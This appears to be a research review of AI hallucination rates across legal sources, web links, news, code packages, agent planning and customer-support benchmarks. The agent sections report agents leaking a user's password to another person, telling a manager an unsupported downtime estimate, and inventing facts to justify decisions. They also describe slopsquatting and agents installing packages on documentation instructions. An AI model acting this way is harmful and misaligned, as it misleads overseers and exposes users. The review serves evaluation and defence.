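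The hardest errors to catch involve a source that is real, relevant and accurately described but does not apply to the user's case. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, give the example of someone who has lost a federal lawsuit against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline to appeal is 30 days. An answer could say yes and cite a federal rule that sets a 30-day limit, but the next part of that rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A person who got that answer on day 40 might give up an appeal that was still open. The answer would pass checks that the rule exists and that it concerns appeal deadlines. Taranukhin and Shwartz propose adding a label for whether each source applies to the facts, place and date in question. They tried the labels on 18 answers they had written themselves. This test shows that the method can separate these errors,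 but it does not measure how often products make them.

### Web addresses that never existed

A product that searches the open web may write out a web address itself and get it wrong, unlike a tool that links to documents in its own database. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested addresses that ten products from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had cited in answers to research questions. They requested each page and looked up the dead addresses in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. They classed a dead address as stale if the archive had a copy and as hallucinated if it did not. By this measure, 3 to 13 percent of the addresses, depending on the product, had probably never existed.

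"Deep research" agents, which search and read over many steps before writing a long report, did worse as a group. The researchers classed 10.7 percent of the agents' web addresses as hallucinated, compared with 4.8 percent for models that run a simpler search. But the group included only two agents. Google's, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a rate of 13.3 percent and supplied almost three-quarters of the addresses, while OpenAI's had a rate of 3.5 percent, below the average for the simpler systems. The gap is therefore evidence about Google's agent more than about deep research in general. At 113 addresses per query, a report from Google's agent would contain about 15 invented links, compared with one or two in a typical report from OpenAI's.

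If a real page went offline before the Wayback Machine copied it, this method counts its address as hallucinated. Rao and colleagues nevertheless call their rates conservative lower bounds, partly because they left out pages that block automated visitors. That reason is weak, since their own check found that 99.7 percent of those pages were live. Better evidence comes from four OpenAI models with a simpler search. Together they cited roughly 110 dead addresses, and the archive had no copy of any. It would almost certainly have held some of them if they had been ordinary pages that later disappeared, so most were probably invented. Even when an address is invented, the article may exist elsewhere on the web.

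Dead links of either kind were more common in some fields than others. In a second test with newer models, 5.4 percent of links on business questions failed, compared with 11.4 percent on theology questions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worst in healthcare, where 17.4 percent of its links failed.

Rao and colleagues also built a link checker called urlhealth, which a model can use while writing to test its links and replace the bad ones. On 435 questions, they report that dead links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1 covers only links that were dead but archived. Another 1.8 percent were probably invented, and the checker could not classify 19.7 percent. When the researchers opened a sample of unclassified links from all three models in a real browser, 11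 percent were dead. That rate would add about two points for GPT-5.1, bringing its total to between 4 and 5 percent, still far below 16. The method also needs a model that acts on the warnings. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, kept proposing addresses that the checker had already flagged, in some cases over 14 rounds.

A working link may not support the claim it is cited for. The checker tests only whether a page exists, so a model could pass by replacing an invented address with any live page on the same subject. Rao and colleagues did not test whether the replacement pages supported the text. They cite a 2023 audit of AI search engines by Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang, in which the citations fully supported only 51.5 percent of sentences.

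### News answers

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and led by the BBC, is the largest recent check of whether sources support answers. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages and found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of them. Sourcing problems were the most common (31 percent of answers), followed by problems with accuracy (20 percent) and missing context (14 percent).

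Sourcing problems included claims that the cited page did not support, missing sources, and attributions that nobody could verify. In one answer about Elon Musk, Gemini used a satirical Radio France sketch as a factual source. Its link for the sketch led to a video from the British newspaper The Telegraph that contained none of the information. Gemini accounted for much of the total, with significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, compared with an average of about 34 percent for the other three products.

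The 45 percent figure can include answers that only leave out important context, and its accuracy category covers outdated information as well as invented details, so it is not a hallucination rate. The raters also had a stake in the result because they were judging how AI companies had used their own employers' journalism. Each question included an instruction to use the broadcaster's material where possible, so a product could be marked down for sourcing problems that would not have counted against it on an ordinary question.

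The type of question made a large difference. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant problems in 47 percent of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, but in only 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A death toll changes daily, so articles about it soon go out of date. The products refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, or about 0.5 percent, counting extra questions that individual broadcasters added.

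### Whether newer models do better

Developers have since replaced all the leading models in these tests. Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The newest model in Das and colleagues' study was GPT-5, and the newest in Rao and colleagues' study were GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. LexisNexis and Westlaw disclose little about the models in their survey tools. None of the studies covers the strongest models available at the end of 2026, so their error rates should not be applied to current products.

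The few comparisons over time give mixed results. The BBC ran a similar audit of news answers a few months before the EBU's. In the BBC's own ratings, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51 to 37 percent between the two rounds, even though the second used free versions. In Das and colleagues' tests on the expert's GDPR questions, GPT-5 with search by meaning hallucinated in 18.3 percent of answers and the older GPT-4 in only 4.2 percent, but by the strict count the rates were 12.7 percent for GPT-5 and 18.3 percent for GPT-4. GPT-4's strict rate is again higher than its broad one, so I would not conclude from these figures that either model is better.

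The EBU said in *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) that it was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026 it was still using the October 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). By then, 10 percent of respondents to the Reuters Institute's annual survey were using chatbots for news. Jordaan's *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (2026) reports that chatbots can get the facts right and still lend legitimacy to conspiracy theories through poor context and judgement, a problem that a count of false statements would miss.

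## Tests of code generation

In theory, code should have low exposure because a computer can easily check much of it before anyone relies on it. But each check detects different mistakes, so how useful it is depends on the kind the model makes.

A model can name a package that does not exist or call a function that a real package lacks. It can also write a program that runs but does the wrong thing, which is often a bug rather than a hallucination. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, separate the two by asking whether a perfect debugger could fix the code without replacing the things the code refers to. By this test, a loop that stops one step too early is a bug, because the method is real and only a boundary is wrong, while a program that claims to shrink every possible file without losing data is a hallucination, because no such method can exist.

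| Mistake | Registry lookup | Compiler or static analysis | Running the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package that does not exist | Catches it | Usually catches it | Usually catches it, because the import fails |
| Invented package name that an attacker has since registered | Misses it | Usually misses it | Too late, because installing the package can run the attacker's code |
| Invented function or parameter of a real package | Misses it | Catches some cases | Catches it if a test reaches that line |
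| Program that runs but does the wrong thing | Misses it | Mostly misses it | Catches it if a test covers that behaviour |

In languages such as Java and Rust, a compiler translates the whole program before it runs and rejects calls to functions that do not exist. Python has no equivalent step, so a call to an invented function causes an error only when the program reaches that line. Many developers therefore use static analysis tools, which inspect code without running it.

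### Invented functions and silent errors

Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026, *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*) tested two common static analysis tools on Python code that six mostly older models had written for three sets of test problems. They report that 8.1 to 40 percent of responses used library features that do not exist, although their detailed results for the three smallest models range from 5.4 to 22.2 percent. The true rates are probably lower, because the researchers identified hallucinations by the type of error message, and when they checked a sample by hand, over a third of the cases on two of the test sets came from an unclear question.

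The tools flagged between 14 and 85 percent of the invented features, depending on the model and test set, but sometimes for the wrong reason. In the hand-checked sample of data-science problems, they flagged 57 percent and identified the actual mistake in 38 percent. On another set, the figures were 19 and 4 percent. Miranda-Pena and colleagues estimate that even a much better tool could catch at most 48.5 to 77 percent, because some failures depend on the data a program receives. Checking code against a package's documentation may help. *Hallucination Inspector* (2026) did this for code that models had moved to a new library interface. It outperformed language models acting as judges and raised fewer false alarms.

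On two of the three test sets, GPT-4 wrote more programs that ran but gave wrong results than programs that failed to run. On the data-science problems, 76.8 percent of its programs ran but only 47.7 percent were correct, so about 29 percent ran but gave wrong results and about 23 percent crashed. A developer without a test suite would have noticed only the crashes.

Dasu and colleagues looked for silent failures more directly by giving 17 open models 270 requests that no program could satisfy. Some were for a package that does not exist, others for an algorithm that would break a mathematical limit. The models hallucinated on 54 percent of these requests and refused 31 percent. Of the hallucinated responses, 47 percent would have failed when the code tried to install, import or call something that did not exist. Another 43 percent could have run, and only a false comment, name or explanation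 would have revealed the hallucination. That split depends on the mix of requests, because the share that could have run was 80 percent for theoretical impossibilities and 18 percent for invented packages and features.

### How often models invent packages

In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) measured baseline rates of package hallucination by having 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. Half of the prompts were questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. Commercial models, all from OpenAI's GPT series, invented 5.2 percent of the packages they mentioned, and open models invented 21.7 percent. Together, the models invented 205,474 different package names.

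Only 7 percent of the output contained an install command, so the researchers also asked each model which packages its code needed. A developer might ask the same question after an error, but this method means many of the package names they counted came from follow-up answers, not the code.

Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 responses. Invented names made up 3.6 to 5.0 percent of package mentions, and 2.2 to 3.4 percent of responses contained at least one. The share of invented names among package mentions was about the same for all five models as for the commercial models of 2024, but the comparison is approximate because Churilov took names only from install commands and import statements. None of the five is among the strongest models at the end of 2026.

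DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the group, had a package hallucination rate of 4.8 percent, so the gap between open and commercial models has closed among the most capable ones. The gap remains for small models. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) tested eight small open models on package recommendations in four programming languages, and between 16 and 48 percent of the recommended packages did not exist.

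Churilov's rate is lower per response than per mention because the average response mentions less than one package. The published counts imply that GPT-5.4-mini mentioned about 49 packages per 100 responses. At the per-mention error rate of 5.02 percent, that is about 2.5 invented mentions per 100 responses. Some responses contained more than one, so only 2.15 percent of responses contained any.

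GPT-5.4-mini refused many prompts, which further lowers its rate per response. If only the prompts each model answered were counted, its rate would be about 3.1 percent, in the middle of the group instead of the lowest. This adjustment is rough because the prompts it answered may have been easier or harder than the ones it declined.

It can be difficult to tell whether a model has invented a package name. Churilov originally compared names with saved package lists from 2025, then checked them against the live registries in November 2026. Every model's rate of invented names fell by about a fifth. Some packages were missing from the old lists but already existed when a model mentioned them. In the same revision, Churilov made a larger correction for Python packages that developers install under one name and import under another, because a correct import statement for these can look like an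 invented package. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the revision removed 296 mentions, of which 189 were correct import names and 51 were packages that already existed.

Djire and colleagues describe a similar source of error. Modules that come with Python do not appear in its registry, and counting them as invented raised the measured rates by up to 9.4 percentage points. Churilov found no such cases. Spracklen and colleagues counted any name missing from the registry lists as invented, so their Python figures may be somewhat too high.

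### Why an invented name is a security risk

Registering malware under a package name that models invent is called slopsquatting. If a developer who installs it is writing a package that other people use, the malware can spread to them too.

The attack works better if models repeat the same invented names. Spracklen and colleagues reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. The same name came back every time for 43 percent of the prompts and never for 39 percent. In their data, 81 percent of the invented names came from only one model, but Churilov found 104 names that all five newer models invented. These were less than 5 percent of Churilov's 2,282 distinct invented names but about 42 percent of all mentions of invented names. An attacker could therefore reach users of several companies' models with a few names, but a registry could also protect many of those users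 by blocking a short list. Attackers already cannot register some of the 104, because an organisation controls the namespace or the registry's rules prohibit the name.

Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or 1.1 percent. One carried malware, which npm removed. The 1.1 percent is not an attack rate, because Churilov did not inspect the contents of 22 others, and researchers and defenders also reserve such names. Churilov had accidentally made the list of 104 shared names public during those months, but people registered only one of them, about the same rate as for unpublished names. With so few names, the comparison could have detected only a large effect, such as a rise from 1 to about 10 percent.

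At least 23 of the names that the models suggested had previously hosted malicious packages, which the registries had since removed. npm now holds 13 of those names with placeholders, which should prevent attackers from registering them.

These figures do not measure how many developers would install an invented package. Spracklen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Lanyado, who published a package under an invented name. It attracted downloads, and other projects came to depend on it. This shows that people act on such names, but one package is not enough to estimate how often.

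### How much depends on the prompt

The share of invented packages varies even among ordinary prompts. In Churilov's test, models invented 2 to 3 percent of the packages they mentioned when answering Stack Overflow questions and about 5 percent on tasks written by a language model.

Two other studies from 2026 found much larger differences. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) gave a small Llama model 300 Python requests and let it try again if their detector flagged a package. It still failed on 0 to 10 percent of routine coding requests and 40 to 73 percent of prompts designed to make it invent something. Djire and colleagues planted invented package names in the prompts. Mistral 7B, the best of their eight models on ordinary prompts, invented 8 to 25 percent of packages on those prompts, depending on the programming language, and 47 to 77 percent when the prompts contained planted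 names.

In tests by Dasu and colleagues, models responded very differently depending on whether a false package name looked plausible. They handled misspelled names of real packages correctly 86 percent of the time, but when a request named a fictional but plausible npm package, they wrote code for it 94 percent of the time. The wording of the request also seemed to matter. Models hallucinated on 64 percent of requests framed as internal documentation and 43 percent of those framed as coming from someone learning the language. Each request appeared in only one wording, so the requests themselves may explain part of the difference, although the ranking held after the researchers adjusted for the type of request.

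Most of the highest rates come from tests of whether a model accepts a false name supplied by the user. Spracklen et al. and Churilov mainly measured whether a model invents a false name unprompted, which is closer to everyday coding. The higher rates are relevant when a developer copies a wrong name from a tutorial or another chatbot and asks how to use it.

### What the defences achieve

A registry lookup is the simplest defence. About 99 percent of the invented names in Churilov's study were still unregistered six months later, so a lookup before installation would have caught nearly all of them. This supports the prediction that an easy check removes most mistakes of this kind.

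Raj and Sahu's results seem to contradict this, because half of their detector's 179 warnings, which often repeated the same name, were about names that already existed on PyPI. But the detector flagged existing packages on signs such as having few maintainers or no link to a code repository, without establishing that they were malicious, and at least one appears to be a genuine Mozilla project. A lookup does miss real packages that are wrong for the task and names that attackers have already registered. Spracklen and colleagues consider a list of known good packages more effective, though someone has to keep it up to date.

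*PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds the lookup into the writing process, a method called constrained decoding. When a model is writing the package name in an install command, the software blocks any text that could not lead to a name on an approved list. This cut invented names in install commands to zero for all five models tested and added only 0.05 to 0.3 seconds per response. The zero follows from the design and does not extend to import statements. The method also depends on the approved list being safe, and a model may still choose the wrong package from it.

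Constraining functions and parameters in the same way was less successful. Miranda-Pena and colleagues restricted three small models to features described in each library's documentation. Invented features became less common in some tests and more common in others. One model, Qwen3 8B, wrote fewer correct programs on all three test sets. In one case, the constraint replaced an invented chart setting with real settings, but the program was still wrong.

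Other defences also have drawbacks. Spracklen and colleagues retrained a DeepSeek model on valid answers, which reduced its rate of invented packages from 16.1 to 2.7 percent but also cut the share of programming problems it solved from 51.4 to 25.3 percent. Giving the model a list of relevant packages with each prompt reduced the rate only to 12.2 percent. In Djire and colleagues' tests, this kind of retrieval lowered the average rate from 29.7 to 18.1 percent but made JavaScript results worse for seven of the eight models.

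### Coding agents that check their own work

A coding agent can run its program, read the error message and try again. This should remove many of these mistakes, but there is little direct evidence on how many. Churilov did not test agents, and Raj and Sahu's system only partly resembles one because it never ran the code. It checked package names, retried, and then passed any remaining failures to a larger Llama model. The share of requests with no packages flagged by the system's own detector rose from 62 percent on the first attempt to 76 percent at the end. The larger model failed on about 84 percent of the requests it received, perhaps because it came from the same family as the first model.

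Miranda-Pena and colleagues come closer to testing self-repair by asking OpenAI's o3-mini to fix programs that had failed. On the data-science problems, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran rose from 76.8 to 85.3 percent, but the share that were correct rose only from 47.7 to 49.3 percent. Most of the repairs had turned a crash into a silent error. On another test set, the share that ran rose by 10.5 points and the share that were correct by 8, so repair can work well. An agent that stops as soon as its program runs cannot distinguish a correct repair from a silent error.

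Running the code is also a poor defence against a malicious package, because the agent has to install the package first. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) reports that coding agents follow installation instructions in documentation without questioning the package's name, source or version. An effective check has to happen before installation and cover more than whether the package's name exists.

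## Tests of planning and acting by AI agents

For an AI agent, "planning" can mean writing a plan, such as a travel itinerary, that a person or a program can check before anyone follows it, or choosing actions one at a time while carrying out a task. An invented hotel in an itinerary does no harm if someone looks it up before travelling. But an agent that makes a mistake while carrying out a task may send an email or delete a file in the same step, which leaves no time for a check.

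### Written plans

PlanBench, released in 2023, is an early test of whether language models can write valid plans. One of its tasks, Blocksworld, is to rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. A program can replay the moves and reject any plan that breaks a rule, such as by lifting a block with another on top of it. The PlanBench paper argued that language models could not keep track of how each move changes the stacks.

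That conclusion is out of date for Blocksworld. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, cite a 2025 study in which GPT-5 matched LAMA, a well-established conventional planning program. In their own tests, Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved problems with more than 100 target blocks, while LAMA began to fail or produce needlessly long plans at about 25. But Gemini was not reliable on the largest problems. In a series that ran from 4 to 220 target blocks, about 58 percent of its plans were valid. They report that the valid plans were as short as possible, but also that Gemini solved only 21 percent of the problems optimally, and these two claims are hard to reconcile. They generated their own problems, so none of these figures is a PlanBench score.

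TravelPlanner, from 2024, sets a task closer to what a customter might ask for: an agent searches a database of flights, hotels and restaurants and writes an itinerary for several days. A plan passes only if it meets all 13 constraints, of which eight cover common sense and five come from the request, such as the budget (*HiMAP-Travel*, 2026). One check is whether the items in the plan exist in the database. The original GPT-4-Turbo agent passed on 0.6 percent of tasks. Wu, Sun and colleagues reported in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (March 2026) that Kimi-K2.5, a leading Chinese model, had a success rate below 15 percent. They also trained a much smaller model for this kind of task, which raised its success rate from 0.1 percent to 62.8 percent.

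A plan fails if it breaks a single constraint, so a low pass rate does not mean that most plans contain invented details. In *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (Nimasha, Wijerathne and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o passed 89 percent of the individual common-sense checks, but only 35 percent of its plans passed all eight. If failures were independent, about 39 percent of plans (0.89^8) would be expected to pass all eight.

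*TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts inventions separately. It uses 800 travel requests and a synthetic database, and a program checks whether every flight, hotel, attraction and rental car in a plan matches a database record. The best of 15 models, GPT-5.6, invented nothing on 94.9 percent of tasks, but only 46.2 percent of its plans for solvable requests met every requirement. DeepSeek V3.2 invented nothing on 94.6 percent of tasks, but only 4.9 percent of its plans met every requirement.

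GPT-5.6 mostly failed on needs that the traveller had not spelled out, such as a disabled traveller's need for places with suitable facilities. It fell short on 53.7 percent of the requests that involved such needs, but these failures are poor planning rather than hallucination. DeepSeek's plans more often failed on timing, with visits outside opening hours or journeys that were impossible in the time allowed. TREK does not count these errors as inventions, although a plan that puts a traveller in a museum before any flight could get there assumes something false. The 94.9 percent is therefore a narrow measure of hallucination.

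The other 267 requests in TREK are impossible, for example because no flight serves a required route. GPT-5.6 declined 97.0 percent of them and gave the right reason. Qwen3-Next, an open model, did so for 23.2 percent. GPT-5.6's rate is much higher than the refusal rates that Dasu and colleagues found for impossible programming requests, but the agents in TREK could search the database to check whether a flight existed.

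### An agent that misreads its situation

MIRAGE-Bench, which Zhang and colleagues released in July 2025, tests the actions an agent chooses during a task. They define a hallucinated action as one that is unfaithful to the agent's instructions, its history or its current observation. An agent is unfaithful to its instructions if it pursues a goal nobody set, to its history if it repeats a step it has already completed, and to its observation if it clicks a button that isn't on the page.

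The password leak described earlier, in which an agent sent Mark Johnson's password to Mike Chen, began with a failed attempt to switch chats. The agent should have clicked a button and then typed Mark's username. Instead, it put the username inside the click command, and the page did not change. Zhang and colleagues attribute this error to poor knowledge of web interfaces, so they do not consider it a hallucination.

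The agent then hallucinated by ignoring the unchanged screen and carrying on as if it had reached Mark. This can lead to another error if Mike replies with a new password of his own, because the agent may take it for Mark's reply and give both accounts the same password.

To find such moments, Zhang and colleagues ran agents in six existing test environments, including a simulated software company and a set of websites. They looked for steps where a known risk had come up and the agent had enough information to respond correctly. They saved everything the agent could see at that step so they could give any other model the same situation and ask for its next action. For the chat cases, they copied the old page over the new one to make the switch appear to fail. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote variations on some of the situations.

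The same model also judged the results. It read the tested model's stated reasoning and its action, then gave 2 points for a faithful action, 1 for an incomplete one and 0 for a hallucination. An incomplete action might be scrolling down to look for a field that does not exist, without inventing the field or reporting the problem. The hallucination rate is the share of actions that scored 0.

There are six risk settings, one of which has two versions. The table gives the hallucination rates of four of the 13 models.

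| Risk setting | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague asks something the agent cannot know | 32% | 37% | 33% | 41% |
| An action silently fails | 39% | 21% | 27% | 46% |
| The goal is impossible | 59% | 46% | 41% | 41% |
| The instructions are vague or misleading | 35% | 20% | 34% | 33% |
| The history contains repeated actions | 35% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
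| The history contains errors that the environment reported | 31% | 19% | 33% | 24% |
| A pop-up appears | 0% | 15% | 2% | 0% |
| All settings | 34% | 29% | 31% | 32% |

Across all 13 models, the overall rate ranged from 26 to 44 percent. The lowest figure, for DeepSeek's reasoning model, comes from an incomplete run because some situations were too long for it. Small gaps between models may not be meaningful. The judge's scores matched human labels in 76 percent of 160 cases. When the researchers reran the judge with random sampling switched on, its scores differed from its earlier ones in 15 to 18 percent of cases.

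Hallucination rates depended more on the setting than on the model. Ten of the 13 models hallucinated most often when given impossible goals. In one such task, GPT-4o was asked to sort a list by a nonexistent column called "Company eye" and selected the "Company" column instead. Pop-ups rarely caused hallucinations, so a test with more of them would have produced a lower overall rate for the same models.

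The results are also consistent with the prediction that agents do worse when they get no signal that they have made a mistake. Eleven of the 13 models hallucinated more often after an action had silently failed than when the history contained an error that the environment had reported. The two settings use different tasks, which may explain part of the gap.

All these models date from 2024 or 2025. *HalluWorld* (2026) tested a dozen models, including the leading ones at the time, in a grid world, a chess game and a computer terminal, where the researchers knew the true state. The leading models made almost no errors about what they could observe directly, but they still misremembered earlier events and mispredicted the consequences of actions. That suggests progress on cases like the unchanged chat window. However, *HalluWorld* tests models by asking them about their surroundings, and an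 agent that would answer correctly when asked whose chat was open may still type the password without checking.

### Hallucinated or just wrong

Zhang and colleagues treat hallucinated actions as a subset of wrong actions, which are any actions that lead to a bad or failed outcome. An action counts as hallucinated only if it comes from invented or misread information. An agent may also act wrongly because it does not know the software, because it plans badly, like a robot that tries to walk before standing up, or because it has lost the start of a long history. The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. Teaching an agent more about an office program should reduce wrong clicks, but it will not necessarily make the agent look at the screen.

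It is often impossible to tell from the action alone which kind of error an agent made. Suppose an agent repeats a completed step. If the history shows the step, the agent has ignored it, and the action is a hallucination. If the history has grown too long and the software has cut off the beginning, including that step, the agent never saw it. Someone watching the screen would see the same click in both cases. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that clicks on "339" when the button's label is "a339". The agent could have invented a button or miscopied the label, and they excluded such cases as too ambiguous.

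The scoring also doesn't separate hallucinations from other errors. In the setting where a colleague asks a question, an agent that overlooks the reply gets the same zero as one that makes up an answer. The made-up answers are more clearly hallucinations. In one case, an agent needed a manager's approval to take down some code repositories, and the manager asked how long they would be offline. The agent answered "1-2 weeks", though nothing it had seen supported that figure.

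That answer also raises a problem for the idea of a subset. If the work had happened to take ten days, the answer would have been correct but still unsupported. It would then count as a wrong action only if acting without grounds is itself an error. Treating it as an error seems safer for an agent with access to other people's accounts, because some of its unsupported guesses will be wrong.

### A broader definition from security planning

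*Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) instead defines hallucination by an action's results. Its system suggests steps for recovering a computer network after an attack. An action is hallucinated if it does not reduce the expected time left to recover, assuming that every later step is the best possible. Patching a vulnerability that does not exist counts, as it presumably would for Zhang and colleagues. Shutting down a real server unrelated to the attack also counts, even if the model read the logs correctly but made a poor decision. But an action based on a misreading of the logs does not count if it happens to speed up the recovery. The two definitions overlap, but each includes cases the other excludes, so hallucination rates measured under them are not comparable.

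Hammar and colleagues' system tries to catch such actions by checking whether the model agrees with itself. At each step, the model proposes three candidate actions and predicts how long the recovery will take after each one. The system then calculates

consistency = exp(−0.9 × average squared distance of the predictions from their mean)

If the predictions are identical, the consistency is 1. Predictions of five, five and six more steps have an average squared distance of 0.22 and a consistency of about 0.82. The system acts only if the consistency is above 0.9, so all three predictions must match if they are whole numbers. It then takes the action with the shortest predicted recovery. If the consistency is 0.9 or lower, the system abstains, gets feedback on the action it would have chosen, and has the model try again.

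In tests on 25 recorded incidents, the average probability of a hallucinated action was 6 percent without abstention and 2 percent with it. The system receives feedback only after it abstains, so this drop reflects both the check and the feedback. The feedback in the experiments explained why an action would or would not work, but a security team may not know this during a real attack. The system asked for feedback 2.24 times on average, and about half of the requests were unnecessary. It needed about 12 actions to recover a network, compared with 16 for the best of three much larger models used on their own.

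The paper also offers a mathematical guarantee that no more than 5 percent of hallucinated choices should pass the check. The researchers set the threshold using 100 sets of candidate actions in which the system's choice was hallucinated, and the guarantee assumes that new cases resemble these. It does not limit the share of passed actions that are hallucinated, which also depends on how many good choices pass. Suppose 20 percent of the model's choices are hallucinated and 5 percent of those pass. If 60 percent of the good choices also pass, about 2 percent of the passed actions are hallucinated. If the check is so strict that only 10 percent of the good choices pass, the figure is about 11 percent. The check also misses any mistake that the model makes in all three predictions.

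### Finding the error afterwards

Another safeguard is to have a model check the record of an agent's work for hallucinations. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on this task in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*. They created each flawed example by planting one error in a real agent's record. These included planning errors, in which the agent acts on an unsupported premise, tool-use errors, in which it invents a tool or enters a wrong input, and perception errors, in which it misreads what a tool returned. In one example, a database gave an author's ID as 5 and the altered record reported it as 8.

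GPT-5.4 had the best accuracy in English, at 72.4 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best in Chinese, at 64.6 percent. Guessing would score about 50 percent, and most models did little better than that in Chinese. Flaws in the test may explain part of the shortfall. People who inspected a sample judged only 84 percent of the planted errors in Chinese valid, compared with 92 percent in English.

On average, the models flagged 84 percent of the records with perception errors, 82 percent of those with tool-use errors and 73 percent of those with planning errors. These figures compare well with the accuracy scores only because they exclude false alarms. If the averages cover both languages, the models must also have flagged around 60 percent of the records with no planted error. A company using such a detector would have to review many error-free records.

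Planning errors are harder to spot partly because they can be slight. In one altered record, an agent looking for an actor's science fiction film decides to check Australian productions first because the actor is Australian. This assumption is unsupported, but many people would call it a reasonable guess. By contrast, a reader can find a misreported ID by comparing two lines of the record.

Planted errors may also differ from natural ones. Qiu and colleagues ran the same 14 models on the 693 records in *AgentHallu* (2026), which contain errors that agents made themselves. Models that caught more planted errors also tended to catch more natural ones, with a correlation of 0.87. For overall accuracy, which also depends on false alarms, the correlation was only 0.17. The English accuracy scores therefore poorly predict which detector would work best in practice.

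Some errors can be detected without a model to judge them. *StateMirror* (2026) describes a tool that identifies the conditions a coding agent's next action depends on, such as a file existing, and checks them on the computer before the action runs. Of the 1,401 hallucinated actions in its test set, 785 involved imports and 311 involved files or their locations, which a computer can look up. This kind of check would not have caught the error of the agent that promised a manager "1-2 weeks".

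### From one step to a whole task

MIRAGE-Bench tests only selected risky moments, so the same hallucination rate could correspond to very different shares of affected tasks. For example, an agent might hallucinate at 30 percent of risky moments and later correct half of those errors. Uncorrected hallucinations would then affect 1.5 percent of tasks if one task in ten contained a single risky moment, but about 28 percent if every task contained two.

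Testing an agent at a single frozen moment also cannot show whether it would have recovered. Some agents chose to look for information when they could not answer a question, but Zhang and colleagues had to score this as incomplete because the test ended before the search began. The saved histories also came from other models. Llama 3.3 70B had produced the earlier steps in the office tasks, and a more capable model might never have got into the same situation.

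Tests of whole tasks avoid these problems, but many record only success or failure. *PlanBench-XL* (2026), which is separate from PlanBench, tests how well agents find and combine tools from a very large collection. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.1 percent of tasks, GPT-5.4 on 51.9 percent and the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini on 3.1 percent. These scores do not distinguish failures that began with a hallucination from those that began with a poor choice of tool.

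*Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) tested eight agents on 750 tasks that required them to investigate a matter on a website and then make a decision. In 12.6 percent of the runs, the agent invented facts and used them to support its final decision. Someone who read only the agent's conclusion and reasons could not easily tell which facts it had invented. The agents also often reached the right part of a site but missed the evidence that mattered, so a run with no invented facts could still end in a bad decision.

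## Customer support in simulations and in real disputes

A customer support bot can do harm by taking a wrong action, such as cancelling the wrong order, or by making a false statement, such as describing a refund rule the company does not have. Researchers mostly test the actions, in simulations. False statements tend to be discovered when a customer complains, and a few of those complaints have reached the courts or the press.

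### How a simulated test works

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) simulates customer service at an airline, a retailer and a phone company. The agent gets a written policy and tools for reading and changing the company's database, which for the airline holds 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. A second language model plays the customer, following a description of who the customer is and what they want. The agent cannot see that description, so it has to ask questions, look up records and work out whether the policy allows the request. When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the database is in the correct state. For example, if the customer had no right to cancel a flight, the reservation should still be there.

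In the phone company tasks, the customer has tools too. Someone who cannot use mobile data may have left the phone in airplane mode, and the agent can fix that only by getting the customer to turn airplane mode off. The models that Barres and colleagues tested succeeded about 20 percentage points less often when they had to guide a customer than when they controlled everything themselves.

The simulated customer also makes mistakes, which cause some of the failures in these tests. Barres and colleagues put its overall error rate at 40 percent in the retail tasks and its critical error rate at 12 percent. In the phone tasks, where the software limits what the customer can do, the rates were 16 and 6 percent.

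### Success on all four runs

An agent may solve a task once and fail it the next time, because both the model and the simulated customer vary from run to run. Researchers therefore often run each task four times and count only the tasks the agent solves every time. This measure is closer to what a company needs, since its agent must solve the same problem for many customers.

Suppose one agent has an 80 percent chance of success on every task. It will succeed on all four runs of a task 41 percent of the time (0.8^4). Another agent always solves 80 percent of the tasks and never solves the rest, so it scores 80 percent whether each task is run once or four times. The two agents have the same single-run score, but a company could route the tasks the second agent is known to fail to human staff. It could not do that with the first agent, which might fail any task.

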